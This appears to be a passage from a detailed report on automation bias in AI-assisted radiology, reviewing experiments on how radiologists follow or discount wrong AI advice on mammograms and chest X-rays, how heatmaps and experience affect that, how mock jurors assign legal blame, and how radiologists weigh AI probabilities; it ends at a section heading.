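The readers' eye movements changed only on the cases the AI got wrong. On the cancers it missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, or about one fewer over a 30-second reading. When the AI put false marks on healthy women's mammograms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues interpreted the first change as reduced search effort and the second as a quicker, more superficial look at the marks.

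The first change fits automation complacency, but it is tiny compared with the fall in sensitivity. An average over the whole case also does not show whether the reader looked at the cancer. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it out of automation bias. Like Alberdi's experiment, this one does not show which error was more common. To find out, researchers would need to report how long each reader looked at each missed cancer, with and without the AI.

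The journal Radiology published the full study in July 2026 with two editorials. In one, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI that performs well might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's accuracy. She recommended that every institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images typical of its own patients. She also asked for particular care with residents and young radiologists, because automation bias might affect their training.

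In the other editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School argued that researchers should evaluate the whole diagnostic system, including the reader, rather than the algorithm alone. They also called for studies of how radiologists' use of AI changes with experience. The Nottingham readers were new to AI, and it is hard to guess whether practice would have made them better or worse at catching its errors. They might have learned which cancers the software tends to miss, or come to trust it more after seeing it succeed for months.

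### Whether heatmaps help readers resist wrong advice

A heatmap could help a radiologist notice a bad suggestion, for example by showing that the software had reacted to a harmless blood vessel. It could also make the suggestion look better supported than it is. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a test of these effects, published in European Radiology in 2026.

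AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Each radiologist read the whole set three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI that suggested a grade similar to BI-RADS, and finally with the same AI plus heatmaps. For 30 percent of the mammograms, the researchers secretly raised or lowered the AI's suggested grade by one.

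In some of these altered cases, radiologists saw the AI's wrong grade before making a decision, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent). In the others, they made an initial reading before seeing the AI's grade, and they changed a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9 percent). Reading independently first therefore gave little protection when radiologists could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Pesapane and colleagues still suggest that radiologists read first and write down their impression. The written record would let the department find cases where a radiologist changed a right answer to a wrong one and use them for teaching, though it would not prevent those changes.

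With heatmaps, the first rate fell to 17.8 percent and the second to 17.2 percent. For the first, the adjusted odds of following a wrong grade were 44 percent lower with heatmaps (odds ratio 0.56, 95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The odds ratio from the raw counts is about 0.38, so the benefit looks smaller after adjustment than the halved rates suggest.

Part of that benefit may not come from the heatmaps. The heatmap session came last for everyone, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had some chance to learn that the AI was often wrong. The errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones because the researchers created them by changing the suggested grade. If the heatmap still came from the software's original analysis, as seems likely, it would sometimes have disagreed with the grade, for example by showing no suspicious area when the grade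 was high. When a real AI makes a mistake, its grade and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no such benefit. They randomly assigned radiologists to see the AI's grade alone, the grade with a heatmap, or the grade with a heatmap and a chart of the features that supposedly influenced it. The three groups made about the same number of errors. Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83 percent of the cases where they were available, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 percent. A senior radiologist had drawn these heatmaps, so they were not real AI output either. In a parallel experiment, showing radiologists a video about the strengths or weaknesses of medical AI beforehand made no significant difference. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment also had heatmaps available, and still followed many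 wrong grades.

Pesapane warned that "a confident algorithm can also make an error more persuasive." Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest how an AI's explanation of its answer might do this. A busy radiologist may use the explanation to justify a decision she was already leaning toward, or may take its apparent sophistication as a sign that the AI is right. A heatmap that highlights the wrong area may draw her eyes away from the right one. Sánchez adds that these explanations are approximations made after the software has reached its answer, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. These are good reasons for concern, but neither Pesapane nor Rezazade Mehrizi found that heatmaps made radiologists follow wrong advice more often.

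Another approach, which Dratsch also proposed, is to tell the radiologist how reliable each AI result is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on such a system, presented at the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. With the system in use, sensitivity was 93 percent, and 94.6 percent of negative results were correct. These overall figures do not show how readers behave when the AI is wrong. A low-confidence warning could help with errors in results the system rates as uncertain, but it would not help with a cancer that the system rates as normal with high confidence.

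### How much experience protects

The least experienced readers were generally the easiest to mislead. When Dratsch's sham AI suggested too high a grade, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed the wrong grade in 41.7 percent of readings when they saw it first, and the most experienced did so in 30.0 percent. With heatmaps, the rate for the least experienced fell to 20.0 percent, but the most experienced still followed the wrong grade in about one altered case in six. Each of Pesapane's two groups had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the whole difference.

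Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant effect of experience, which they measured by how often and how recently participants had read mammograms. More than half of their radiologists read fewer than ten a week, so the group may have included too few specialists to show an advantage from experience.

The effect was clearest in a study of brain scans rather than mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. On some scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers called 63.3 percent of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 percent after seeing the false mark. The rate fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 percent for very experienced readers.

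These results suggest that experience protects readers against false alarms, since an expert can recognize a marked spot as harmless. Experience may protect them less when the AI has marked nothing. The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years of experience and still missed many cancers they had found on their own. But that experiment included no beginners, so it cannot show whether less experienced readers would have done worse.

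### Results when the AI was mostly right

Experiments built around the AI's errors cannot show whether it helps overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment with a more ordinary mix of cases. Twelve screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had cancer, with and without AI. An eye tracker again recorded where the radiologists looked. The software was Transpara, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

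The average AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent (735 to 785 correct readings out of 900), an increase just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Specificity and reading time hardly changed.

With AI, the radiologists also looked at the area of the cancer for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but did not look there any sooner. The share of the breast that came near the center of their gaze at any point fell from 11.1 to 9.5 percent. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move on, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look.

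Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, which is true when the AI has marked the cancer. But a cancer the AI has missed lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. The behavior that raised the average score in this experiment could therefore have contributed to the missed cancers in Nottingham.

The two results can both be true of the same software, because an AI can raise a radiologist's average sensitivity while making her miss some cancers she would have found without it. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers find those cancers 32 percentage points less often than they would alone, as in Nottingham. This lowers their overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. If the AI raises their sensitivity by more than about 3.6 points for the other nine cancers in ten, they still find more cancers in total than they would alone.

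Gommers thought the risk from wrong advice was relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as accurately as radiologists do. Greater accuracy makes wrong advice rarer, but it does not help radiologists recognize it. Gommers also said that radiologists need training in how to question AI output and should feel accountable for their own decisions. Her group is now studying whether it is better to show the AI's results immediately or only when the radiologist asks for them.

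### Why missed cancers are harder to correct than false alarms

In these experiments, experienced readers often dismissed the AI's false alarms but found fewer than half of the cancers it had missed. In Rezazade Mehrizi's study, radiologists also made the same kind of error as the AI more often when its grade was too low (73 percent of their grades were also too low) than when it was too high (58 percent were also too high).

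In a Swedish experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. As in Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a pair of them then discussed any that either had flagged. They did this first without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's software. With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent and specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. The radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without AI, and found 16 they had missed the first time.

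The readers changed from flagging a mammogram to clearing it in 168 individual readings, and from clearing to flagging in only 6. Of the 168 dropped suspicions, 111 were about healthy women and 57 were about women with cancer. Readers had been unsure about nearly all of these suspicions, rating them 3 on a five-point scale. One reader dropped 29 percent of suspicions about architectural distortion, a subtle pulling of the breast tissue, but only 8 percent of those about calcifications, which are easier to see.

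The AI's threshold explains some of this imbalance. The researchers took it from an earlier study, which had matched the AI to the average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. At that threshold, the AI flagged 276 of the 758 mammograms. Without the AI, the radiologists had flagged 444, reading a set in which half of the women had cancer. In most disagreements, therefore, the radiologist was suspicious and the AI was not, so radiologists had many more chances to drop a suspicion than to add one.

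Al-Bazzaz and colleagues separate two effects that other researchers often treat as one. An AI can shift a reader's threshold toward its own, so that she misses fewer cancers but recalls more healthy women, or the reverse. It can also lead her to repeat both kinds of error when the AI makes them. The first effect is not always harmful. Here, the number of women whom the radiologists classified correctly rose from 562 to 610, because the drop in healthy women recalled was larger than the rise in missed cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common cancer is among the women and how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. The Nottingham results could reflect a similar shift, since the readers there also recalled fewer women both with and without cancer.

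A shift in threshold is probably not the whole explanation, because false alarms are also much easier to check than misses. The radiologist can usually inspect a marked spot in a few seconds. If there is no mark, checking the AI means searching the whole image again, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce.

Readers sometimes accept false alarms. Dratsch's beginners followed grades that were too high, the inexperienced readers of brain scans accepted false marks, and radiologists using CAD recalled many healthy women. The evidence for the asymmetry is strongest for experienced readers using an AI that gives healthy women few marks or low scores.

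Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They add that developers should do this without increasing the number of marks, since the median reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. Lowering an existing product's threshold would reveal more cancers but also mark more healthy tissue. The software in Nottingham already displayed regions that scored as low as 10 out of 100, so its threshold could not go much lower. Finding the remaining cancers without adding many false marks would require a more accurate model.

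## Chest X-ray experiments on recorded AI advice and legal blame

In the mammography experiments, the radiologists had no reason to care who might later see the AI's answer. But some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a radiologist overrules the AI and is wrong, a patient's lawyer could use that record against her. Researchers have tested whether a saved result changes how radiologists read, and whether jurors blame a radiologist more for disagreeing with an AI that was right.

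### The same X-rays with the AI's answer kept or deleted

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published an experiment on saved AI results in 2023. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in a corner of the image, and an experimenter read the result aloud over a video call. The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results themselves and used the same ones in all three sessions. Twelve of the results were wrong, with eight healthy patients labeled abnormal and four patients with cancer labeled normal.

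In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said they would delete it. In the last, they again said the result would stay on file, and the supposed AI also drew a box around any region it flagged as suspicious. The table shows how often the radiologists made errors on the 12 X-rays for which the supposed AI gave wrong answers.

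| Session | Missed the cancer (4 cancers the AI called normal) | Recommended an unneeded CT (8 healthy patients the AI called abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

On the other 78 X-rays, where the AI was right, the radiologists did better with its help than without. The unaided session always came first, so this helps to rule out an effect of order. On the cases the AI got wrong, the radiologists missed more cancers and also raised more false alarms when they used it. If they had only become more reluctant to recommend a CT, as may have happened with recalls in Nottingham, they would have missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms.

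The experiment was very small. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who had partly seen through the cover story. The other five each read four cancer cases per session, which gives only 20 readings, so 33.0 percent is between six and seven missed cancers, 26.7 percent is about five and 20.7 percent is about four. The percentages come from a statistical model, so they don't correspond to whole numbers of readings. The gap in missed cancers between the kept and deleted sessions is about one reading and could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The gap in false alarms is about two readings out of 40, although it was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

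The radiologists' miss rate rose by 30 percentage points when they believed the AI's answer would be kept and by 24 points when they believed it would be deleted, so most of the increase did not depend on whether they expected the answer to be kept.

The effect of the boxes is harder to interpret. The AI had called four X-rays with cancer normal, so they had no boxes, yet radiologists missed fewer of these cancers in the session with boxes than in the kept session without them (p = 0.04). The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times and seen the AI make the same 12 mistakes twice, so familiarity could also explain the improvement.

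The unaided miss rate of 2.7 percent is unusually low because the researchers assigned the wrong AI answers to cases that radiologists were likely to get right. They argue that people are harder to mislead about clear cases, so the effect would be larger in practice. That is possible, but real software tends to miss harder cancers. Radiologists would also miss more of these unaided, so there would be fewer correct readings that wrong advice could change.

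### Boxes compared with example images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a much larger experiment by a team whose senior authors were the radiologist Paul Yi and the computer scientist Chien-Ming Huang. Of the 220 physicians who took part, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and, after each one, saw a diagnosis suggested by a sham AI, which they could accept, edit or reject. Some physicians also saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical example of the same diagnosis from another patient.

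For each physician, the researchers randomly chose two of the eight X-rays to pair with wrong advice. Every X-ray therefore appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so the wrong advice was not concentrated on harder images.

When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis in 92.8 percent of cases with boxes and 85.3 percent with example images. When it was wrong, they were right in 23.6 percent of cases with boxes and 26.1 percent with example images, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes made correct advice more useful without clearly making wrong advice more harmful. But only 429 readings included wrong advice, compared with 1,306 with correct advice, and these could have been too few to detect a modest harm.

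Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Yi's team called this "simple trust" and warned that it could lead to over-reliance. Each box supported the AI's suggested diagnosis, as a real system's explanation usually would, whereas Pesapane's heatmaps may have contradicted the altered grades.

Like Dratsch's experiment, this one had no unaided readings, so it could not measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Most of the wrong suggestions named the wrong disease, and only one called an abnormal X-ray normal. That patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Ten of the 48 physicians who saw the wrong suggestion made the right diagnosis, compared with 149 of the 170 who saw the correct one.

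### Whether readers can tell a good AI from a poor one

Radiologists could limit the damage from wrong advice if they learned how far to trust each tool. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested whether readers respond differently to a good AI and a poor one. Twenty chest radiologists and ten radiology residents first read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The researchers then divided the readers into two groups of equal ability. In a second session, one group used an AI trained on a full dataset, and the other used one trained on a tenth of it. The readers did not know there were two versions.

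With the more accurate AI, the readers' AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82, their sensitivity for individual cancers from 53 to 63 percent, and their specificity from 88 to 94 percent, according to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023). With the less accurate AI, the AUC stayed at 0.75.

Readers still often followed the poor AI. They changed their original diagnosis to match its suggestion in 229 of 386 cases (59 percent), compared with 224 of 334 (67 percent) for the good one. They seem to have noticed some difference in quality, but not enough to stop following advice that did not help them on average. In one example from RSNA, a radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a three-centimeter cancer when reading alone, then called the same X-ray normal after seeing the poor AI's normal result.

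The good AI was right on every easy X-ray but on only 39 percent of the hardest ones, where radiologists most needed help. Its overall score does not show this gap. Readers' experience and attitudes toward AI did not predict how accurately they read with it. One of the researchers worked for Lunit, the company whose mammography software the Nottingham team tested.

### How mock jurors assigned blame

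Bernstein's group studied how disagreement between a radiologist and AI affects legal blame in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist being sued over a missed brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The participants, all adults living in the United States, answered one question, which Xi and Shroff (2025) quote in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Bernstein's group counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

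The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One did not mention AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had found it. One version in each pair included an error rate for the AI. If the AI had missed the abnormality, the rate given was its false omission rate of 1 percent, the share of scans it calls normal that are abnormal. If the AI had found the abnormality, the rate given was its false discovery rate of 50 percent, the share of scans it flags that are normal.

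| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher than with no AI (p = 0.01). For lung cancer, it was 13.5 points higher. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share was about the same as with no AI.

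Learning the error rates greatly reduced blame in the brain-bleed case. In the lung cancer case, blame fell by only 5.6 and 7.1 points, which could be chance in groups of about 136 people. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein said that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the 50 percent rate, since jurors can see why a radiologist might dismiss an alarm that is false half the time. It fits the 1 percent rate less well, because a tool with that rate is very accurate. Jurors may instead have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if such a good AI missed it. Their answers to one yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between these explanations.

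Most participants blamed the radiologist even when there was no AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* links such judgments to hindsight bias, the tendency to think something was obvious once you know the answer. It quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that jurors who can see an abnormality once it has been pointed out find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A correct AI alarm probably makes the miss even harder to excuse, because the software flagged the abnormality before the harm occurred.

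People also judge treatment decisions more favorably when an AI agrees with them. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts use juries.

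In the story, an AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, a doctor gave a cancer patient one of the two doses, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision from 1 to 7. Americans rated giving the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended the other dose. They rated giving the nonstandard dose 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when it had not. The AI's agreement therefore raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. The German physicians gave their lowest rating to doctors who rejected an AI's advice to use the standard dose (5.31, compared with 6.03 for accepting it), so physicians as well as lay jurors penalized doctors for rejecting that advice.

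### Reading the scan once or twice

Mock jurors were more forgiving if the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by Bernstein's group, published in Nature Health in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist still cleared it. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it.

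*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when she did two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the level of blame when no AI was involved. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in both versions, so participants apparently gave her credit for the extra care.

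In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that a second reading takes more time but probably lowers the legal risk. A radiologist who fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to read independently first. The benefit to patients is less certain, because reading first gave little protection against wrong advice in Pesapane's experiment. The juror experiment also did not test whether a first reading protects the radiologist when the AI missed the bleed.

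### When deferring is safer for the doctor

Suppose the AI flags a scan that a radiologist thinks is healthy. If she recommends more tests, the patient bears the worry and discomfort, and the patient or an insurer pays. If she dismisses the flag and is wrong, there is a record that the AI was right. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown who worked on these experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." So ordering a test she considers unnecessary may be sensible for her, even if it is bad for the patient. Doctors had this incentive before AI, since most mock jurors also blamed the radiologist for a miss when no AI was involved, but a record of a correct AI flag strengthens it.

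Fear of legal blame may explain some of the false alarms that radiologists accept from AI, but it is a much weaker explanation for missed cancers. If the AI calls an X-ray normal and the radiologist suspects cancer, she takes little legal risk by recommending a CT. If she goes along with the AI and both are wrong, jurors blame her about as much as if she had missed the cancer without AI. She therefore has little legal reason to drop her suspicion. The keep-or-delete experiment is consistent with this: saving the AI's answer significantly increased unneeded CT recommendations but not missed cancers. Automation bias and complacency are better explanations for the cancers that radiologists miss.

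There may be an exception when jurors know that the AI is rarely wrong when it calls a scan normal. In the brain-bleed case, 34.0 percent blamed the radiologist for missing a bleed that such an AI also missed, compared with 56.3 percent when there was no AI. A radiologist who expected this leniency would have less legal reason to search carefully after the AI called a scan normal.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the juror experiments are good evidence that an AI's finding affects how people judge a radiologist in a written case. They are poor evidence about verdicts because participants read a short account and answered alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. Most malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury. Tacconelli and colleagues add that their experiment assumed the patient had already been harmed. A doctor deciding whether to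 overrule an AI would also need to know how likely that harm is.

There is less evidence that radiologists defer to AI because they fear blame. The keep-or-delete experiment tested this most directly, but it had five readers and a sham AI, and nobody faced a lawsuit. Real legal risk might have produced a larger effect, but the experimenter's repeated reminders may have made the radiologists think about the record more than they would in a clinic. A better test would compare how often radiologists overrule the AI in hospitals that save its results and in hospitals that delete them.

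One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that documenting whether he or she had accepted the AI's advice could affect liability. But all ten were concerned that relying on AI without thinking critically could itself be negligent, which is a legal reason not to defer. In the economic model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), liability can either reduce or increase AI use. Physicians use AI too little at intermediate levels of liability because they fear being blamed. At high levels they use it too much, because liability also pushes the developer to make the AI more accurate.

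Some radiologists who use AI report little difficulty in overruling it. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, some were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable with it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. These reports may not match what the radiologists do. In the experiment by Yi's team, the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy but did not significantly change their confidence or how useful they found the advice.

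## An experiment in which 227 radiologists gave AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether radiologists rely on AI too much overall. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than most of them. They gave its predictions too little weight, and on average they did no better with it than without it. The experiments with wrong advice show that an AI can lead radiologists into error, but they don't show overreliance in general, because most of them concentrate on cases the AI got wrong. The economist-led team first issued the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

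### How the experiment worked

Each radiologist read some X-rays in each of four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs, and laboratory results. The AI used only the image, so the experiment could separately measure the effect of the AI's predictions and the effect of information the AI lacked.

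The AI was CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding but did not mark its location on the image. The radiologists gave their own probabilities by moving a slider, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a pale area where something other than air fills part of the lung) and any abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

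Of the 227 radiologists, 159 read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, each read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The last 35 each read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. This fixed order was also a weakness of the Nottingham experiment. The other 192 radiologists went through the conditions in random order.

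Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, set the standard for a correct answer. They read all 324 patients' X-rays with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 percent. This standard is expert opinion and does not prove disease, but many chest findings have no definitive test. The participants agreed with the specialists about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, so they do not seem to have been unusually weak or careless. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

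### Why better information did not help on average

The AI's AUC was 0.85 on the two main findings, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones, the AUC rose to 0.88, higher than that of 86 percent of the radiologists.

When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent, but they did not become more accurate. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which counted as either 0 or 100 percent. With the image alone, the average error was 22.6 percentage points. With the AI's predictions, it was 0.3 points higher, a difference well within chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.5 points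 to a worsening of about 1.1, so a large average benefit is very unlikely. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4 percent. Readings with the AI also took about 6 seconds longer, a 4 percent increase from about 154 seconds.

The average effect was near zero because a gain in some cases offset a loss in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20 percent, but less accurate when it gave a probability between roughly 20 and 60 percent. Few patients had AI predictions above 80 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to predictions that high.

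A radiologist who weighed evidence perfectly would not show this loss, because she could ignore an uninformative prediction and so would do no worse on average for having it. The radiologists must have made some mistake in combining the AI's prediction with their own reading.

### Two mistakes in weighing the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues described these mistakes with a model based on log-odds. Odds compare the chance that a finding is present with the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The natural logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.4. On this scale 50 percent is 0, lower probabilities are negative and higher ones are positive. The scale is useful because separate pieces of evidence simply add up. The model is

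log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from her own reading).

The weight on the AI's evidence is b, and the weight on the radiologist's own reading is d. Both would be 1 for a perfect reader who counted only what the AI added to what she already knew. In the version that best fitted the radiologists' answers, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight. This is automation neglect, which the study defines as b being smaller than d.

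The other mistake was to count the same evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so if a faint shadow makes her suspect disease and also raises the AI's estimate, that estimate partly reflects evidence she has already considered. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists overlook this and treat the AI's prediction like the result of a separate test. The study calls this signal dependence neglect. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted the data much worse.

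An invented example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose 15 percent of patients have an airspace opacity, and a radiologist reading alone puts one patient's chance at 20 percent. She then sees the AI's prediction, which is either 30 percent or 5 percent. Suppose the AI's predictions are right on average, so that 30 percent of patients given a 30 percent prediction have the finding. The evidence from the AI is the log-odds of the finding among patients with a given prediction minus the log-odds among all patients.

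| Step | AI predicts 30% | AI predicts 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds for patients with this prediction | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| Log-odds for all patients (15%) | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Evidence from the AI (first row minus second) | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| AI's evidence × 0.26 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Her own log-odds (−1.4) × 0.88 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Sum | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Her new probability | 27% | 18% |

Although a prediction of 30 percent is below half, it counts as evidence for the finding because it is twice the usual rate. But if the AI's prediction was based on the same faint shadow that made the radiologist say 20 percent, it gives her no new information. She should stay at 20 percent, but she rises to 27. About three of those seven points come from giving her own reading slightly less than full weight, which pulls her toward 50 percent. If the AI usually gives more than 50 percent to shadows that turn out to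 matter, a prediction of 30 percent is evidence against the finding, and she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists' average probabilities rose when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, while a perfect reader's would have fallen.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20 percent, the AI predicts 5 percent, and the correct estimate given both readings is 10 percent. If she lowers her estimate only to 18 percent, it is more accurate than before but still too high. This is why the AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, but helped less than it could have.

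Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself. If that is a reader's only mistake, her estimate moves toward the right answer but not far enough, so any change the AI makes to her decision is an improvement. Double counting can move a reader's estimate the wrong way, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not solve the problem. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI's evidence full weight but still counted the shadow twice, she would reach about 8 percent when the AI predicted 5 percent, which is an improvement, but about 42 percent when it predicted 30 percent, which is worse than before.

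Fear of legal blame might also make radiologists raise their probabilities when the AI rates a finding as likely, but not lower them when it rates the finding as unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this idea, in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. That version cannot explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a finding a very low probability.

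The double counting is better supported than the exact weights. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's stated probabilities to match how often the finding was present, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, making the two weights nearly equal. The version with double counting still fitted best. The clearest sign of underweighting, which doesn't depend on the fitted model, is that when the AI's prediction was below 20 percent, radiologists who could see it were still less accurate than the AI alone.

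CheXpert's predictions were also too high. They averaged about 31 percent for the largest group of radiologists, but the specialists judged each of the two main findings present in only about 15 percent of patients. A radiologist who took a prediction of 30 percent at face value would have been too suspicious even if she allowed for the shared image. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI's numbers.

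### How radiologists can underweight an AI and still follow its mistakes

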